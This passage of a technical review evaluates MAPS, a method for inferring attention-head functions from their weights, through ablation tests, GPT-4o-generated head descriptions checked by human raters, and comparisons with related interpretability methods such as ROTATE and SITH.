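| Pythia 12B, copying | 9 | 150 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Pythia 6.9B, adjective to comparative | 27 | 124 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| GPT-2 xl, country to capital | 60 | 38 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
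| Llama-3.1 8B, country to capital | 5 | 19 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1 70B, country to capital | 26 | 118 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1 70B, name copying | 14 | 205 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1 70B, noun to pronoun | 12 | 154 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The results are clearest in Pythia 12B. Removing the 75 top-scoring heads, out of 1,440, reduced its accuracy on capitals from 0.97 to 0.00, while its accuracy on the control tasks went from 0.89 to 0.90. Removing 75 random heads left accuracy on capitals at 0.95. Across the ten relations tested in this model, removing the top-scoring heads reduced accuracy by at least 32% of its original value, and removing random heads reduced it by at most 13%.

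Removing 19 heads from Llama-3.1 8B lowered its accuracy on capitals from 0.89 to 0.22. The model evidently depends on attention heads for this task, even though few of them have high scores.

Elhelo and Geva describe the test as removing the heads that MAPS classifies as implementing a relation, but they usually removed many more. For capitals in Pythia 12B, they removed 75 heads, of which 31 pass the 15% threshold. For name copying in Llama-3.1 70B, they removed 205, of which only 14 pass. The test therefore supports the ranking of heads more than the threshold. Capitals in GPT-2 xl are an exception, since accuracy reached zero after they removed 38 heads, all of them above the threshold.

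Some of the control results are hard to interpret. In Pythia 6.9B, removing 124 random heads cut accuracy on comparatives from 0.52 to 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.18 between runs. Removing the top-scoring heads did more damage, but much of the loss may come from removing so many heads at once. In GPT-2 xl, removing the object-to-superclass heads cut accuracy from 0.71 to 0.32 on that task and from 0.71 to 0.41 on the control task.

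The choice of control tasks also favours MAPS. Elhelo and Geva used a relation as a control only if it shared less than 15% of the target relation's heads. This makes sense for testing whether the damage depends on which heads are removed, but it excludes the tasks that the removal was most likely to harm. In Pythia 6.9B, four of the ten relations had no suitable control.

Relation heads are mostly in the middle and upper layers, while the random heads came from the whole model. Random heads from the same layers as the relation heads, with outputs of similar size, would have made a stricter comparison.

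### Small drops in the Llama models

Removing heads had less effect in Llama-3.1 70B. Accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.05 on name copying and from 0.84 to 0.29 on capitals, but six of the eleven relations lost less than 10% of their accuracy. Accuracy on noun to pronoun stayed at 0.98 with 154 heads removed. In Llama-3.1 8B, accuracy on English to Spanish rose from 0.94 to 0.97.

One possible reason is redundancy, meaning that the model has several ways of producing an answer and removing one set of heads leaves the others in place. This is a conjecture, since Elhelo and Geva did not test it, but redundancy does occur elsewhere, as with the backup name movers in GPT-2 small. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, 2025) reports that language models contain several small groups of heads that are each sufficient for a task, and that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. In *Large Vision–Language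 Models Get Lost in Attention*, Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026) replaced learned attention weights with preset values, such as random noise, in models that process images and text. On most datasets, the models did about as well as before or better. This suggests that where heads attend can often change without hurting performance, though the same may not be true of what they write.

MAPS may also have identified the wrong heads for some relations. This may have happened for noun to pronoun in Llama-3.1 70B, where the correlation between static and dynamic scores was also weak. But it can't be the whole explanation, because in Llama-3.1 8B the correlation for noun to pronoun was strong (0.89 without context), and removing 35 heads still had no effect. In such cases, the MLPs may perform the mapping, or heads may perform it at earlier positions, which the ablation left untouched.

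### What a removed head was carrying

Even a large drop in accuracy only shows that the model needed the heads, not that they supplied the capital. They might have carried more general information about the prompt, as the Qwen2.5-7B head that Quirke studied did. Quirke tested for this by copying a head's output into a different prompt, which Elhelo and Geva did not do.

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports a similar experiment on name copying. It studies a stage of training when models do worse than chance at the task with Mary and John because they favour the repeated name. The researchers found the heads that push towards this name, then substituted a different name at the positions the heads read from. They take the result as direct causal evidence that the heads copy whatever name is there. They also checked the heads' value-output weights, much as MAPS does, and one head had a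 copying score of 0.674. They treat this check only as supporting evidence, because an output can decode as copying even if that part of it doesn't cause the model's behaviour.

The same experiment would suit country-to-capital heads. Changing the heads' input from France to Egypt, while leaving the rest of the model alone, should move the answer from Paris towards Cairo. That would connect the entries of M to the model's answers much more directly than ablation does.

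### Later use of MAPS

No independent group appears to have replicated these tests as of late 2026. Later papers tend to cite MAPS without using it. Xi and colleagues, for example, mention it as a way to study heads without recording their behaviour on each prompt.

The closest follow-up, also from Geva's group, is *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026), which applies the same general idea to MLP neurons. A neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so the method splits its weight vector into directions that each score a small set of tokens very highly. It finds these directions without running the model on text.

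Their main test avoids the circularity of the correlation test. They had a language model describe each direction and write examples that fit the description and others that didn't, then checked whether the fitting examples activated the neuron more strongly. In layer 18 of Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, they did for 71% of directions, compared with 49% for the better of two alternatives based on sparse autoencoders (networks trained to split a model's activations into simpler features) and 25% for a random baseline. The descriptions drew on texts that activate the neuron as well as on its top-scoring tokens, so these results don't measure vocabulary projection alone. In layer 4 of Gemma-2 2B, an early layer, the figure was 46%.

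## Describing a head when no operation is chosen in advance

Relation scores can only detect operations listed in advance, and the 20 relations leave nearly 80% of the heads in GPT-2 xl without a label. A longer list would help, but it is impossible to check every group of source tokens that might share an operation, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2^50,000 subsets. Elhelo and Geva therefore added a second procedure that starts from the head. It finds the tokens on which the head acts most strongly, looks up which tokens the head promotes for them, and has a language model describe the pattern.

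### Choosing which rows to read

Elhelo and Geva see two problems with describing a head by the largest entries of M, as Dar and colleagues did with their lists of 50 token pairs. First, a token with a long embedding gets large entries whatever the head does. Suppose Egypt's embedding in the France and Egypt example were (0, 10) instead of (0, 1). Egypt's entry for Cairo would rise from 1 to 10 and exceed France's entry for Paris, which is 2, although the head's weights have not changed. Second, the largest entries may come from only a few rows. In the extreme case, all 50 pairs have the same source token, and the list describes how the head treats only that token.

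Their alternative is the saliency score, which compares the length of a token's embedding before and after multiplication by W_VO:

σ_t(W_VO) = ‖e_t · W_VO‖ / ‖e_t‖

Here e_t is the embedding of token t, and double bars denote a vector's length. France's embedding (1, 0) becomes (0, 2), so its score is 2 / 1 = 2. Egypt's embedding (0, 1) becomes (1, 0), so its score is 1 / 1 = 1. With the longer embedding (0, 10), Egypt's output would be (10, 0) and its score would still be 10 / 10 = 1.

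After ranking tokens by this score, one takes the same number of top targets from each selected row, so no single row can dominate. The resulting pairs are almost entirely different from the largest entries of M. For heads in GPT-2 xl, the average Jaccard similarity of the two selections (the number of shared pairs divided by the number in either selection) is 0.01, so two selections of 100 pairs each would share about two. This low overlap doesn't show which selection describes the head better.

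The score corrects for length only on the source side, so a target token with a long unembedding can still rank high in many rows. This may be reasonable, since the model uses the same unembeddings to predict the next token. But *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, which also looks for the tokens most associated with each head, rescales the unembeddings to equal length to make hard-to-interpret tokens less prominent.

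A head's most salient tokens also tend to reflect what it does most strongly. Singular value decomposition splits W_VO into pairs of reading and writing directions, each with a strength. A token scores high if its embedding lies mostly along the strongest reading directions. In the example, the strengths are 2 and 1, and France and Egypt each lie exactly along one reading direction. If a head handles time periods with a strength of 2 and names with a strength of 1, its most salient tokens will probably all be time periods. Many heads pass the test for several relations, so their most salient tokens may reveal only the strongest ones.

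### From salient tokens to a description

For each head, Elhelo and Geva took the 30 most salient tokens and the five highest-scoring targets in each token's row. They gave these 30 lists to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it for one sentence describing the input tokens and one describing the clearest pattern in the mappings, or the word "Unclear" if there was no pattern.

The table shows part of the lists for two heads. Repeated words are separate tokens that may differ, for example, by a leading space.

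| Head | Token read | Five highest-scoring tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B, 16.11 | weeks | months, month, summer, season, year |
| | month | year, Year, year, Year, yearly |
| | years | decade, decades, aging, century, life |
| | overnight | month, week, weeks, acci, months |
| GPT-2 xl, 26.2 | Jedi | lightsaber, Jedi, Kenobi, droid, Skywalker |
| | Klingon | starship, Starfleet, Klingon, Trek, Starship |
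| | Skyrim | Skyrim, Magicka, Bethesda, Elven, Hearth |

GPT-4o described head 16.11 as linking time periods to longer ones, such as weeks to months and months to years. It described head 26.2 as linking science fiction and fantasy terms to others from the same or related fictional worlds. Neither function is among the 20 relations.

Only the first of these is an operation in the sense used so far. One could write "time period to next longer period" as a list of pairs and compute a relation score for it. Head 26.2 has more of a topic than an operation. It maps one piece of genre vocabulary to several others, and no single target is correct for "Jedi". Head 15.3 of Pythia 6.9B falls in between. It maps "Roosevelt" to years such as 1943 and 1941, "Napoleon" to 1800, and "lantern" to 1870, 1880 and "Depression". Someone listing relations in advance would probably not think of "person or object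 to its era".

Sometimes GPT-4o explained in a sentence that it saw no clear pattern, instead of writing "Unclear", so Elhelo and Geva treated every response containing the string "clear" as finding no pattern. They note that this can only overstate the number of heads without a pattern. For example, the rule would discard a good description that contained the word "nuclear". The lists contain only tokens that a head promotes, so the procedure doesn't show which tokens a head suppresses.

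### How many heads get a description

Elhelo and Geva ran the procedure on all 2,224 heads of GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of them. The share was 60% to 96% in the middle and upper layers, but only 20% to 60% in the early and last layers. The low rate in early layers is consistent with the relation scores.

They sorted 107 of the heads with a described pattern into three types:

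| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 38% | month to year |
| Algorithmic | 36% | water to Water |
| Linguistic | 26% | inhib to inhibition |

The last example completes a word from its first piece. A list of relations between whole words can't include this operation, but the procedure can find it because M has a row for every word piece.

### How often people see the same pattern

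A language model asked to find a pattern may find one in noise. To measure this, five graduate students checked a random sample of 272 heads, 138 from Pythia 6.9B and 134 from GPT-2 xl. For each head, they saw the 30 lists and GPT-4o's description, and decided whether at least 20 of the lists showed a pattern. A pattern counted if the mapping was clear or if the targets were closely related, as when every token maps to a number. A theme shared only by the source tokens didn't count.

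For 80% of the heads, GPT-4o was right about whether a pattern existed. In 87% of its errors, it described a pattern that the students could not see. It described a pattern for 95% of the heads where the students saw one. The students rated fewer than 2% of its descriptions as poor, but they gave this rating only when they had seen a pattern themselves.

These figures considerably lower the headline result of 62%. If 87% of the 20% are false alarms, about 17% of the sampled heads received a spurious description. Subtracting this leaves roughly 45% of heads with a described pattern that people also see. This is an estimate, because it applies rates from 272 heads to all 2,224.

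The study's other figures allow a rough check. Missed patterns account for the other 13% of the errors, or 2.6% of the sample. They are also about 5% of all the patterns the students saw. The students therefore saw a pattern in about 52% of the heads, and GPT-4o also described one in about 49% of the heads. The difference from 45% may come from rounding or the choice of sample. On either calculation, a little over a quarter of the descriptions are spurious, and when the students saw no pattern, GPT-4o still described one about a third of the time.

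The true figure could be lower, because the students saw GPT-4o's description, which may have led them to see patterns they would not have noticed by themselves. It could also be higher, because GPT-4o's instructions did not include the rule about 20 lists out of 30, so some of the "spurious" descriptions may fit a dozen lists well. Running the procedure on random matrices, like those Elhelo and Geva used to check the relation scores, would have measured more directly how often GPT-4o finds patterns in noise. To reduce such errors, they suggest combining several responses or having a strong model check each description against the lists. A newer model might also make fewer errors.

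The students found fewer patterns in the lower layers, and more of GPT-4o's descriptions there were inaccurate, so a description of a head in a middle layer is probably more trustworthy than one of a head in a lower layer.

Even an accurate description only summarises the lists. Elhelo and Geva used relation scores in both the comparison with heads' actual outputs and the ablation test, and did not run either test on GPT-4o's descriptions. This would be easy for a head like 16.11, since one could turn the description into a set of token pairs and compute a static and a dynamic score. It would be harder for a head like 26.2, whose description doesn't predict any particular target.

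### Global and specific heads

Saliency scores also give a rough idea of how broadly a head acts. Elhelo and Geva measured input skewness, which is high when a head acts much more strongly on a few tokens than on the rest of the vocabulary. They also measured output space size, which is the number of different top targets across all tokens, as a share of the vocabulary. For this measure, they did rescale the unembeddings to equal length. A head that maps every word to its first letter would have a very small output space, while one that capitalises every word would have a large one. In both models, input skewness rises and then falls sharply in the early layers, then stays fairly level. Output space size generally shrinks from layer to layer, with a slight rise at the end. They hypothesise that early heads act on fewer inputs, while later heads map many inputs to a small set of outputs. The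 terms "global" and "specific" are ambiguous here because they can describe a head's inputs or its outputs. The paper uses a head that maps every token to the end-of-text token as an example of both, since it is global in its inputs and specific in its outputs.

### What top tokens miss

Later work that reads weights directly gives reasons to be careful with lists of top tokens. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* ranks tokens by how much of their unembedding lies in the space that a head can write to. In GPT-2 small, the top tokens are often easy to interpret for heads in the middle and late layers. Head 9.4 is associated with personal pronouns and head 8.5 with punctuation such as question marks. Head 10.6 has many political words among its top tokens, yet Wang and colleagues had classified it as a backup name mover. The projection-kernel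 researchers could not tell whether the head makes political words more likely. They ran the model on web text to find out which tokens each head promotes, but the results weren't meaningful because most of the text was unrelated to the heads' top tokens.

This problem affects MAPS less because it pairs each output with an input. A mapping from "weeks" to "months" reveals more about a head's function than a list of time words would. The pairs help less when all the inputs and outputs belong to one topic, as with head 26.2. Head 10.6 shows that a head's apparent topic may have little to do with its role in a known task.

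Top tokens can also obscure a mixture of functions. ROTATE, which Avrahamy and colleagues use to split the weight vectors of MLP neurons, is meant to separate these functions. It searches near the original vector for a direction whose token scores have high kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values are extreme and the rest are close to average. It then hides that direction's top tokens and repeats the search, 50 times in the main experiments.

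ROTATE was compared with a much simpler decomposition, which takes the 50 highest-scoring tokens of the original vector as the first group, the next 50 as the second, and so on. On 20 neurons of Gemma-2 2B, the simple version did worse than chance. Only 10% of its groups led to descriptions that predicted what activates the neuron, compared with 17% to 24% for random groups and 46% to 47% for ROTATE. In another test, a language model had to pick which of five candidate descriptions explained a neuron's response to a text. Guessing would be correct 20% of the time. The model was correct 4% of the time with the simple groups and 55% to 60% of the time with ROTATE.

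The two methods find very different tokens. In a sample of 20 neurons, 97.1% of the top tokens in ROTATE's directions were outside the top 200 of the original vector. Their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, close to where a randomly chosen token would fall. An ablation test suggests that the directions do belong to the neuron, even though their top tokens rank so low in the original vector. Removing one direction from the weights brought the neuron's activation close to zero on texts that matched that direction, and left it nearly unchanged on texts that matched other directions.

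A neuron has one vector and therefore one ranked list, whereas a head has a separate row of M for every source token. The mixing is probably less severe for heads, since different functions often apply to different tokens, but it could still happen within a row. If a head maps countries to both capitals and languages, the row for "France" has to include both, and five tokens may not be enough to show them.

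### Splitting a head before describing it

SITH is the method closest to MAPS in what it analyses. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared space. SITH splits the W_VO of each vision head into singular directions and describes each direction separately, so a head's weaker functions get descriptions too. Dar and colleagues had also divided heads into simple parts, one for each of the head's internal dimensions. Many pairs of value and output matrices multiply to the same W_VO, and those parts depend on which pair the model learned, while singular directions depend only on W_VO.

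To describe a direction, SITH chooses a few phrases from a large dictionary of concepts. It starts with the closest phrase, then adds others that account for what is left over and also resemble the phrases already chosen. One direction was described by a mixture that included "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". Gentile and colleagues also tried listing the closest phrases, which is more like what MAPS does with tokens. The lists were coherent but covered only a narrow part of each direction's content, so a direction for "a red apple" might get only "apple" or only "red". Extending the lists to 50 phrases barely helped.

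They also tested the descriptions by editing the model. The Waterbirds dataset contains pictures of birds against backgrounds that don't match their habitat, and CLIP often relies on the background. When they removed the directions whose descriptions were about backgrounds, accuracy on the worst-performing group of images rose from 47.9% to 70.6%. Removing the same number of directions at random lowered it to 45.1%. This is causal evidence that the descriptions identify something the model uses. There is still no such evidence for GPT-4o's descriptions of heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B.

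SITH would not transfer directly to those models. It can use whole phrases because CLIP's text encoder places them in the same space as images, while M is limited to single tokens. Describing what a head writes also leaves out which input leads to which output. For example, labelling a direction "capital cities" would not show that the head maps France to Paris. Elhelo and Geva make the same criticism of Millidge and Black, who used a language model in 2022 to interpret the singular vectors of attention heads.

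Other recent work also gives a head more than one description. Bushnaq and colleagues list several labelled components that each head reads and several that it writes. Cho and colleagues object to sorting heads into a growing catalogue of named types. They instead use singular vectors to place heads in a continuous space, where researchers can compare what heads do without naming each one first.
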